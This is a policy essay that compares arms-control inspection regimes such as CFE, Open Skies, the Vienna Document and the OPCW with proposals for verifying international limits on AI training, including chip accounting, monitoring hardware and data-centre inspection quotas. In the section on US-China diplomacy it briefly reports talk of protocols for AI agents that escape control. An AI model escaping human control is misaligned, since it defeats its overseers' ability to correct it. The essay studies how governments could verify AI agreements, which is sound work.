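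The staff still have to spread their visits among countries. Under one OPCW guideline, at least 50%, and if possible 60%, of the states with inspectable industrial sites should receive an inspection each year. The OPCW reported that 50 of the 79 such states (63%) received one in 2014. NATO's members competed for inspections in Russia and cared much less about inspecting the smaller eastern states. An inspectorate with a rule like the OPCW's also visits countries that no rival is worried about. This treats members more equally but leaves fewer inspections for the countries that worry other members most.

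### The Vienna Document

The simplest way to use a quota is first come, first served. The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among the 57 OSCE states, works this way. Watson (2020) counts it with CFE and Open Skies as one of the three parts of Europe's conventional arms control system. The Vienna Document sets no ceilings on weapons. Every December, each state describes its forces to the others, down to brigades and regiments. An earlier edition, published by CVCE (2005), an archive of European documents, also requires each state to declare its number of units and the resulting yearly quota of evaluation visits.

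During an evaluation visit, officers check what a state has declared about one unit. Under the 2011 edition, a state must accept one such visit a year for every 60 units or part of 60, up to a maximum of 15. It must also accept up to three inspections a year, according to the OSCE's summary. Each inspection covers an area where inspectors want to look for military activity. No country can make more than one of the three inspections, or more than a fifth of the evaluation visits if the quota is five or higher.

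A state with 400 units would have to accept seven evaluation visits and three inspections a year, whereas CFE's final rate would have required 60 inspections. If the state had given false figures for 40 of its units, seven visits chosen at random would have a 52% chance of reaching at least one of them, compared with more than 99% for 60 CFE inspections.

States participating in the Vienna Document do not negotiate over who will visit whom, so they do not need to distribute quotas each year, as under Open Skies, or divide up active quotas, as under CFE. Georgia could not have stopped Vienna Document visits the way it stopped the Open Skies flights of 2018.

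The drawback is that members may inspect the wrong countries or use up a state's quota too early. If a state must accept three inspections a year and three friendly states each inspect it in January, it can refuse a worried neighbour in October. Limiting how many times each country can inspect it does not prevent this if the state has enough friends. CFE tried to prevent it by limiting inspections within a group and forbidding members to use them to evade verification.

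States used the Vienna Document in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2021 Ukraine invoked it to demand an explanation of Russian military activity near its border, and Russia did not attend the meeting Ukraine requested. In November and December, Russian officers visited Latvia to inspect its forces, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*. Russia could thus use its own rights under the document while refusing to discuss its military activity. Richter's *A Framework for Arms Control* describes the effort to modernise the document as stalled.

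### The Balkan agreement

The 1996 arms control agreement in the former Yugoslavia combined inspection by members with help from an international body. It followed the Dayton settlement, which ended the war in Bosnia, and limited the same five kinds of weapon as CFE. Before the agreement, Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro) had about 61% of these weapons, Bosnia and Herzegovina 23% and Croatia 15%. The agreement set limits for Yugoslavia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Croatia in a ratio of about 5 to 2 to 2.

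Simonet notes that the agreement also adopted CFE's information exchange, methods for destroying weapons and intrusive inspections. Its members met in a commission modelled on the JCG. But these governments had only just stopped fighting, and the OSCE gave them much more help than the CFE members had received from anyone.

Lippert estimates that the OSCE assigned the equivalent of 20 to 50 full-time staff to the agreement. Its special representative was an international civil servant, and other countries lent officers for the inspections. The OSCE's people took part in inspections alongside the parties and could comment on what they saw, but the parties kept the right to decide formally whether anyone had broken the agreement.

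An outsider on the inspection team could be useful even without the power to give a verdict. When an American inspector and his Russian escorts disagreed in 1992 about the boundary of a declared site, only the two sides recorded what happened. In a similar dispute in the Balkans, an OSCE official could have told both governments, and others, where the fence was and who had closed the gate.

The OSCE helped run the agreement until the end of 2014, when it handed its remaining responsibilities to the parties. They had almost two decades of experience by then and have run the agreement themselves since.

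The OSCE's help may not have been decisive in the agreement's success, since the region was small, none of the parties was a great power, and NATO-led troops were stationed in Bosnia. Lippert counts the agreement as a full success partly because the Kosovo war of 1999 did not involve fighting between its members. Still, it is the closest example of CFE's rules with an outside body added, and it has outlasted CFE as a working system.

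### Cost

An international inspectorate saves each member the expense of training its own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW's inspectorate has about 100 people, while Germany's centre for CFE had 400 in 1992. They also report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. CFE members took about five years to carry out that many inspections.

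These comparisons make the central model look better than it is. Many of the Germans were escorts, whom Germany would have needed in any case. An IAEA activity may also be a much smaller job than counting the weapons of a tank regiment. A new organisation has to recruit and train people before it can start inspecting, whereas the CFE members could begin with officers they already employed. It may also have trouble keeping its staff. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say drives experienced people away.

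Running costs depend mainly on the task. The OSCE's mission in Ukraine cost more than a hundred times as much per year as the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), but it kept people in the field all year in a war zone. The commission's budget also left out the aircraft and crews.

### Sovereignty and secrets

Governments give up some control when they let an international body choose which sites to inspect, judge compliance or manage its own staff. In a reciprocal quota system they keep these powers but, as Lippert points out, so does every other member. A state that insists on a veto will probably have to accept that the other members have one too.

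A state can keep a veto even when an international body carries out the inspections. The OSCE's mission in Ukraine had its own management and published its own findings, but it needed the consent of every OSCE member to continue, and it ended when one refused. An international body's voting rules can therefore affect a state's sovereignty more than whose staff carry out the inspections.

Inspection by rivals is intrusive in a different way, because an officer who has come to count tanks may also notice how well the crews train or which radios they use, and report it to his own army. Lippert cites the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott's argument that an international organisation is less likely to seek such intelligence. But its staff may include officials on loan from governments, and Lippert notes that these officials typically remain under some guidance from home. A host might therefore prefer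 escorted inspectors from a known rival to an international team whose loyalties it has to guess.

CFE members could act on their own secret intelligence without disclosing it, but an international inspectorate has to rely on what governments pass on. Governments may withhold intelligence if nationals of the suspected state work at the inspectorate, and they could also pass on misleading tips. The inspectorate can reduce this dependence by collecting its own data. In the Uppsala database, international inspectors use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties.

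### Credibility and willingness to accuse

Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider a finding from a neutral body harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This matters most to governments that took no part in the inspection. If American officers report too many tanks at a Russian base, a country friendly to neither side has little reason to take their word over Russia's. A report from an international body would give that country a firmer basis for deciding which side to believe.

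The governments most directly threatened may trust their own officers more than an international body's inspectors. NATO members competed to send their own teams to Russia even though they had access to one another's results. An independent finding also does not oblige anyone to act on it. The United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003 even though the assessments of United Nations inspectors contradicted its own.

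Members can also keep quiet about what they find, perhaps to protect a trade deal or to respect an ally's wishes. A small state may not dare to accuse a powerful neighbour. International staff have less reason to hold back, and the mission in Ukraine went on reporting violations for years. But under the quota system, a government can accuse another without anyone's permission. The United States named five CFE members in breach of the treaty in 1998, although the JCG could not have reached such a finding without the consent of all five.

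An international inspectorate still depends on its members for challenge inspections, because a state usually has to request one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that no state does so when a great power backs the suspected violator. Routine inspections avoid this problem whether members or an international body carry them out. A CFE member could send a team to any declared site without giving a reason, and the host could not treat the visit as an accusation because it had already agreed to accept a certain number each year.

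## What AI inspectors would check and who would send them

A CFE inspector could answer most questions by counting tanks and guns. An AI agreement would more likely regulate how people use computer chips, and that is much harder to see. For example, a rule might require states to declare every training run above a set amount of computation and let others monitor it. In a training run, a developer feeds data through an AI model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Analysts measure a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations.

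Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a strict version of this rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute is an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models, even those above the limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

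An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a thousand chips would need 29 days to reach the upper threshold but only seven hours to reach the lower one. CFE inspectors gave 36 hours' notice before arriving in a country. With that much notice, a developer could start and finish an undeclared run just above the lower threshold before the inspectors arrived.

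### What a visit to a data centre can establish

Inspectors in a data centre can count the chips, note their type and compare both with the owner's declaration, much as CFE inspectors did with tanks. They can also seal equipment and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe international inspectors doing this work, mainly to check that declared chips stay in the building. They think such inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access.

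Inspectors could also check the wiring to see whether chips can train a large model together. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while chips that answer users' questions only need to send out short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users efficiently but could not join in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading any code, but would have to keep monitoring them because a technician could reconnect the groups after a visit.

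Inspectors could use a site's electricity use as a rough check on its number of chips. If a site draws 10 megawatts but its declared chips would use only 1.5, its owner would need to explain the difference. But power use mostly reflects how hard the chips are working. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably use it to tell training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training. They think it might be feasible if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn the power pattern of each kind of work.

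Inspectors visiting a data centre cannot tell which computations it ran last month. The chips look the same after an illegal training run, and the resulting weights are a file that someone can copy and take elsewhere. By the time inspectors arrive, the operator may be using the same chips legally to answer customers' questions. A regiment with too many tanks, by contrast, remains in violation until somebody moves them, so an inspector who arrives a month late may still find them.

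Inspectors who visit one site also learn little about the others. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together over long-distance connections. CFE inspectors had a similar problem with hidden tanks. The treaty left tank factories unmonitored, but Scher and Thiergart would start monitoring at the chip factories and track the chips from there, because few companies can make such chips.

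Scher, Abecassis and colleagues add a rule that no one may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who collected many such sets could go much faster, so the limit works only if inspectors or intelligence agencies can find people who do this.

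The size at which a training run matters will also shrink. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that, because of better algorithms, reaching a given level of ability takes only a third as much computation each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's run of 10²⁴ operations in three years with less than 4 × 10²², which is why their draft also restricts research into better algorithms. The CFE negotiators did not have to worry that an army would need only a third as many tanks each year to achieve the same effect.

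### Accounting for past computation

Verifiers need records to find out what happened between visits. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Verifiers check the register and then work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

The lower the threshold, the more complete the register has to be. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or just under 10% of the total. Verifiers who can account for more than about 90% of the month's chip-hours can rule out such a run at that site. To rule out a run of 10²² operations, they would have to account for more than 99.9%. A violator could also spread the 10²⁴ run over a year, using only 0.8% of the site's chip-hours for that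 year.

The register could be false, so verifiers would re-run a sample of the declared work and compare the results. The odds of sampling a false entry follow the same formula as for random visits to declared sites. If a tenth of the chip-hours in the register are false, verifiers who re-run 30 chip-hours chosen at random have about a 96% chance of including at least one false one. If only one in a thousand is false, they need to re-run about 3,000 for similar odds.

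These figures depend on a re-run always exposing a false entry, which nobody can guarantee yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists testing for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. Even honest work may not reproduce exactly, because AI models can give slightly different results when run twice.

Re-running also requires the code and data, which a developer may have spent years keeping from competitors. Soldiers at a CFE inspection could cover sensitive equipment and still let inspectors count the tanks, but a developer cannot hide code in this way because the verifiers need to check it. Scher and Thiergart propose a mutually trusted data centre, though they call it "a tall order". All parties would have to believe it was secure enough not to leak. The inspected state would send the sampled work there, and the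 other side could learn whether the results matched without seeing the work itself.

Another approach is to attach monitoring devices to the chips. A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange and checks it against the declared work. In one design, a secure processor next to each chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can communicate with. The enclosure may destroy the chip if someone tampers with the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

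Chip makers could also build the monitoring into the chips. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers in different places. It would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they point out that a state would have to trust the chip's supplier and might need to replace insecure chips.

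### The inspectors in the main proposals

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, combine these methods in a scheme with six layers. The first is security features in the chips. The next two are external devices, namely network taps and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues intend each layer to verify compliance on its own if a state implements it fully, so that a violator would have to defeat all six.

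The scheme is designed for runs that use thousands of chips for several months, so it suits a rule with a high threshold better than one covering the seven-hour runs that the draft agreement would also monitor. It has states checking one another's compliance, and focuses on the methods rather than on who would employ the inspectors. To protect secrets, both sides would examine the monitoring devices beforehand, and small, physically secure groups of computers would analyse the data.

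The intelligence layer would work much as satellites did under CFE. A state can use it without anyone's permission, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties find the results hard to verify. A country without a large intelligence service would again have to decide whether to believe the claims of a country that has one.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a broader study by Harack, Trager and colleagues published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small data centres and treaties that cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. Under the main parts of its plan for regulating data centres, states would install purpose-built verification hardware in them and create a mutually verified data centre for computations that reveal nothing private.

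The shared data centre could be on a neutral site. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states assess each other's compliance. They treat the choice of institution, including whether an international one is desirable, as a political question. A shared data centre leaves that choice open, because either a standing body or officials from several states could run it.

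Scher and Thiergart refer to international inspectors, but they framed their report as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could check each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe an organisation in the most detail. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the verification. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips, and better monitoring devices would later allow fewer inspections.

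The draft agreement combines something like a central inspectorate with support for independent checks on others' compliance by the two largest members, the United States and China. Other countries would join the agreement but would not govern it at first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues chose this partly because a small council can change the rules quickly. They want to avoid the kind of deadlock possible in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, where one of the 34 members could stop everyone's flights. But a country outside the council would have much less influence than Georgia had there.

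| Proposal | Who would check | Access | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors | Counting chips, cameras, control of wiring, sometimes code | Re-running work in a mutually trusted data centre |
| Baker and colleagues | States, with no particular inspecting body at the centre of the scheme | Data from chips, taps and sensors; staff interviews | Jointly examined devices and secure analysis |
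| Harack and colleagues | Member states, with an international institution as an option | Verification hardware in data centres | A mutually verified data centre |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body under a US–China council, plus the two states' own efforts | Continuous physical access to chips; challenge inspections | Fewer inspections once devices improve; some risk of leaks remains |

None of the four proposals includes quotas like those in CFE or Open Skies among its main recommendations. The draft agreement includes challenge inspections as one of several ways to find hidden chips, but its outline doesn't set the number a state must accept. A quota would also have few separate visits to count at sites where inspectors were always present. The proposals agree that states need cooperation inside data centres, but that doesn't mean they support a reciprocal quota system.

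The four papers' agreement on other points also counts for less because several of them share authors. Aaron Scher is an author of three, and Miles Brundage, who founded an institute for AI verification, is an author of two.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought most of the technical verification methods they reviewed would need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip and device layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

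An agreement signed before then would have to rely heavily on visits, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The inspectors' nationality would matter most in these early years, because people would be doing work that sealed devices might later do. A visiting engineer from a rival state could learn how a company cools or connects its chips, even without seeing any code.

### Two states first or an inspectorate at once

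One analysis from the Uppsala research sprint recommends starting with bilateral oversight and adding an inspectorate later, while another recommends setting up a purpose-built inspectorate now.

Starting with the United States and China has practical advantages. Most frontier AI development takes place there, and each could send its own experts without first creating an organisation. There is also precedent, since the parties ran almost all the inspections in the bilateral treaties that the Uppsala teams studied.

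But a two-state arrangement might not stay useful for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would then need to bring in other countries at about the time they had learned to inspect each other. Those countries might object to rules two great powers had written for themselves, as several European governments did when Washington and Moscow settled the dispute over Soviet weapons in 1991.

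An inspectorate created now could treat new members equally from the start. It could also develop monitoring devices that no single government controlled, and its staff could practise while the technology was still immature. But governments would have to pay for it and give it authority before they had agreed on what it should inspect. If the first two members disagreed about its powers, they might have no inspections at all, whereas they would have to agree on much less to arrange a few reciprocal visits.

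The two recommendations are easier to reconcile for equipment than for inspectors. Two states could begin by visiting each other's data centres while engineers from many countries tested the devices that an inspectorate would later use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also favour proceeding in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, though the final agreement they propose is much stricter than anything governments now discuss.

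In 2026 an article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and foreign policy, argued that solving one AI verification problem can worsen another. The proposals contain several examples, and Harack and colleagues call the most important one the transparency-security tradeoff. The openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. Inspectors who can read a developer's code will find it easier to recognise a forbidden run, but also easier to steal the code.

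A network tap avoids the need to trust the company that made the chip. But the tap has access to the data passing between chips, so a spy who gained control of it might learn more than a human inspector could. Both sides can examine the tap before they install it, but they then have to make sure nobody alters it.

Devices that can switch off chips could stop a forbidden run immediately, but whoever controlled them could also use them against a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would make abuse less likely, but a violator or its ally could block a justified shutdown if it were one of those parties. The CFE parties had the same problem in their Joint Consultative Group, which made decisions by consensus.

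These conflicts do not rule out verification, but they mean that a negotiator cannot judge each method separately and add up the benefits. A state that accepts more monitoring of its chips might reasonably ask for fewer visits by foreign engineers in return.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have not got as far as negotiating inspections. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. They did agree to keep talking. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Mint reported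 in *US-China AI hotline?*

Such a channel could be useful if, for instance, an AI system from one country broke into a computer network in the other and the first country's government wanted to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But each government would choose what to tell the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked how the two governments would define an incident and who would sit at each end of the line.

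American expectations for the dialogue were modest. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak reported in *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* that he had earlier mentioned protocols for AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons. Exchanging test methods would help inspectors later, because both sides would need to agree on what a test result means, but it would not let either side check whether the other had used the methods.

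Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing had objected. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

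Bessent gave the most specific result of the talks on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

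Monitoring the two leaders' understanding would be very hard. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious work, because armies are secretive and the weapons move around. An inspector could count the drones on a base, but could not tell from looking at them whether an officer would approve each attack in a war. Inspections could help more with large training runs, but the leaders have reached no understanding on those.

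The two governments also differ on who should set the rules. In September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Trump, quoted by VOA, opposes "any form of globalist regulation". China might still refuse an international inspectorate, because supporting the United Nations is much easier than letting its staff into a Chinese data centre. The American position would make a bilateral arrangement more likely than a new international body, if Washington wanted inspections at all.

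The reported results of the two summits include no offer by the United States or China to admit inspectors to its data centres, though either government may have raised the idea in private. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Britain hopes to involve more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a pact setting common AI safety standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a December 2026 Greek report based on a Politico article, describes the idea as close to a coalition of the willing. Few people know what form the pact would take, and Burnham would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. British officials expected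 him to begin with private talks after he took over the G20 presidency from Trump in December 2026.

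## A quota system worked out for AI data centres

Governments have not yet discussed inspections in their talks on AI, so the treaty rules have to be tested on an invented case. In it, seventeen states agree to limit AI training. State A declares 60 data centres and its rival, state B, declares 40. The other fifteen states have 20 in total, with one each in ten states and two each in five. Most of the fifteen belong to neither side.

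The CFE treaty's final inspection rate was 15% a year, with at least one inspection for every state that had declared anything. Those rules would produce the following quotas.

| Host | Data centres | 15% of them | Inspections to accept | Share of all inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 9 | 9 | 30% |
| B | 40 | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| Fifteen other states | 20 | 3 | 15 | 50% |

The minimum would put half the inspections in states that together have a sixth of the sites. The same rule did no harm in CFE, where one inspection of Luxembourg among hundreds made no difference. But AI data centres are few, and many countries have only one or two.

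The rule on challenge inspections would skew the distribution further towards countries with few known chips. A would have to accept two a year and B one, since 23% of their quotas comes to 2.07 and 1.38. Each of the fifteen small states would also have to accept at least one, so they would account for fifteen of the eighteen possible challenge inspections.

Without the minimum, a state with a single data centre might never have to admit inspectors, because 15 per cent of one site is 0.15. A company from A could then move forbidden work to that state.

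### Real counts by country

Nobody seems to have published a complete count of large AI data centres by country. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a partial count by Oxford researchers, who studied nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies. They found AI chips in 132 "regions", or clusters of large, connected data centres, in 33 countries. Of these regions, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union.

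At 15%, rounded down, the United States and China would each have to accept three inspections. The other 31 countries have 84 regions between them, and each would have to accept at least one inspection. The two leading countries would therefore receive six inspections and the others at least 31, which is even more lopsided than the invented case. The count also leaves out data centres that AI companies run for themselves.

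Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks individual sites using satellite pictures, building permits and company statements. Its list has 99 sites, most of them in the United States, including 37 in five states. An earlier version had 86 sites, only three of them Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart drawn from that version, attributes the low Chinese number to the limits of open sources. If the list were complete, China would have to accept only one inspection a year.

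According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, those 86 sites held about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, so more than half was elsewhere. Under an agreement, each state would declare its sites, and the others would compare the declaration with their own estimates. The two might well differ, as they did over the missing Soviet objects in 1990.

### What nine visits could find

A has to accept nine inspections among its 60 sites. If one site is breaking the rules, inspectors who choose at random have a 15% chance of visiting it in a given year. If three sites are breaking the rules, the inspectors have a 39% chance of visiting at least one of them.

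These odds assume that the violation is still there when the inspectors arrive. Suppose instead that the forbidden training run lasts three months and leaves no trace that inspectors can recognise afterwards. If inspectors spread their visits evenly over the year, a visit to the right site has a one in four chance of falling within the run, so the chance of catching a run at one site drops to about 4%. If three sites each carry out part of the run over the same three months, the chance of catching at least one of them is about 11%.

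CFE's rule that no single country could claim more than half of another's inspection quota would weaken the system further, since B could make only four of A's nine inspections. The rule hardly mattered to the West in CFE, because sixteen allies could inspect the Soviet Union and pool what they found, but B has no such allies. The other five inspections go to states that may have little interest in A's data centres, or may not tell B what they saw. With four visits, B has a 19% chance of reaching at least one of the three violating sites, compared with 39% for all nine.

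B would get even fewer visits under Open Skies. Article III of the Treaty on Open Skies also limits a state's visits to any one other state to half of the visitor's active quota. B's active quota could be no higher than its passive quota of six, so it could visit A at most three times.

Without the limit, B could claim all nine inspections, and the other fifteen states would know only what B chose to tell them about A.

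### Counting sites or computing capacity

A quota based on the number of sites gives governments a reason to merge them on paper. If A declared its 60 data centres as 30 larger ones, its quota would fall from nine inspections to four. Each team would have twice as many chips to examine, and under CFE rules it would still have at most 48 hours.

The boundaries of a data centre are hard to define. Epoch AI normally treats buildings less than about ten kilometres apart as one site if they have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. But trackers disagree about large campuses. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Google's sites at Omaha in Nebraska and Council Bluffs in neighbouring Iowa separately, while *Data Centers 2026* describes them as parts of one cluster. Counting them as one site would halve the number of inspections, and it has some technical justification because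 companies increasingly train models across several buildings or campuses.

If a rule applies only to sites above a certain size, companies have an incentive to build several smaller ones instead. If an agreement covered only data centres with at least 10,000 chips, a company could build four with 9,000 each and declare none of them.

Negotiators could avoid both problems by basing quotas on computing capacity, since a country's total stays the same however owners divide it into sites. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of simple arithmetic. A quota based on sites would count Colossus 2, an American site with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, the same as a large site in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates has 81,000.

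*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15%. Suppose A and B have these shares. Ignoring the minimum, a quota of 15% of the 120 sites gives 18 inspections, which the two methods divide very differently.

| Host | Inspections by number of sites | Inspections by capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 13.5 |
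| B | 6 | 2.7 |
| Fifteen other states | 3 | 1.8 |

Weighting by capacity sends inspectors to where most of the chips are. But A would have to accept five inspections for every one that B accepted, and might refuse to sign. The method also could not work alongside the Open Skies rule that a state may not make more visits than it receives, because B could then make only two or three visits in total.

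Governments would also argue over the measurements. The capacity study covered only AI supercomputers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader estimate by Synergy Research Group, which puts the American share of all computing capacity at 54%. With that share, A would have to accept about ten inspections instead of 13 or 14.

Outsiders can check part of a declaration using overhead images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts recognise an AI data centre from its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. They have much more trouble telling which chips are inside. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China had about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September the figure was 31,885, according to Globaia (2026), although the latest satellite observation was from January. The lower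 figure assumes that the site has 213,211 Nvidia H20 chips, each of which counts as about 15% of an H100. Inspectors could find out which chips the site has in a single visit.

Capacity also changes much faster than the size of an army. Globaia's figures for the 86 sites rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in September 2025 to 13.9 million a year later. CFE members exchanged their lists every December, but an AI agreement would probably need new declarations every few months.

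### Data centres that foreign companies run

The CFE treaty counted an inspection against the quota of the state that owned the unit, even if the unit was abroad. Suppose a company from state A runs one of the two data centres in a small state, C. Under the CFE rule, an inspection of this site would count against A's quota. A's officials would escort the inspectors, and C would let them into the country.

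An advantage of this rule is that A could not lower its quota by building abroad. Richardson and colleagues examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, accounting for 48% of the total investment. Chinese companies operated 8%, accounting for 5% of the investment. The figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects.

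CFE's second limit, on the number of inspections in each territory, causes the trouble. In C, the limit would be 15% of two sites, or 0.3 inspections. The minimum would still require C to accept one inspection of its own data centre. But A would already have met its minimum at home, so it would not have to accept an inspection of its site in C.

If A's companies ran eight sites in eight small states, A would have 68 sites and a quota of ten inspections. Inspectors could use nine in A itself, but the limits in the eight host countries would prevent them from using the tenth. A would know that none of the eight foreign sites could be routinely inspected. The same limit allowed dozens of inspections of foreign forces in Germany, because Germany had hundreds of objects.

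Ownership is also less clear for data centres than for tanks. In Norway, the American company CoreWeave has about 20,000 chips in a building rented from another company, much as an army might keep its own tanks on a foreign base. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* describes a harder case in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips planned for the site, but OpenAI, an American company, will use them. By early 2028 the site could have about two million H100-equivalents, more than any data centre has now. Inspections there would count toward the Emirati quota if the agreement assigned chips to the country of their owner, and toward the American quota if it assigned them to the country of their user.

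Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments can claim jurisdiction over the same data centre: the state where it stands, the operator's home state and the state whose users have data there. Whether any of them can get in depends partly on the company. A government may need a law or a court order before a company has to admit foreign inspectors, whereas a general can order a military unit to admit them.

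Under the CFE protocol (text at FAS), inspectors could enter a building that one state used with another's permission only if a representative of the state using it was among the escorts. If an AI agreement had the same rule, inspecting a data centre that the United States used in Abu Dhabi might require an American official to join the Emirati escorts, and the United States could delay the inspection by sending nobody.

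### Dividing visits without alliances

NATO's members divided their inspections through the Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC), but the fifteen small states have no alliance or similar committee. If B takes four of the nine inspections A must accept each year, and A takes three of B's six, the fifteen are left with five visits a year to A and three to B. If they took turns, each would visit one of the two powers about every two years.

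They could also give visits to whichever states ask first, as under the Vienna Document, but A's allies could then take all five places. A yearly negotiation, as under Open Skies, would prevent this, but one government could hold up everyone's visits, as Georgia did in 2018. Fixed groups would force neutral states to side with A or B, and the lists would become outdated when governments changed sides.

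Open Skies groups are more promising because states can form or leave them on six months' notice. Suppose six of the fifteen states form a group and share one inspection team. If visits are shared evenly among the states, the group can expect about three of the eight each year. A team that travels three times a year can keep its skills, but a state inspecting alone would travel only every second year and have to start almost from scratch each time.

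States outside the group would need some protection, because its members could give all their visits to the member most hostile to A. Open Skies transfers outside a group need the host's consent, and A would surely refuse to let another country give B its visit.

### Borrowed experts and shared reports

Most of the fifteen states would have few engineers who understand large AI clusters. Both treaties let a state include other members' nationals on its team. Under the same rule, C could lead a visit to A with two engineers from B.

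A would have reason to object. If engineers from B joined three of the five small-state visits to A, B's people would visit seven of A's nine inspected sites, although the limit was meant to allow B only four. Under CFE rules, A could strike individual names from the list of inspectors. But if it struck every engineer from B, C might have nobody left who could judge what the team saw.

Inspectors would need less expertise if their task were narrower. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they could visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks (the cabinets that hold them) to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. A technician can learn to recognise a broken seal without knowing how to train a model, and does not need to see any code.

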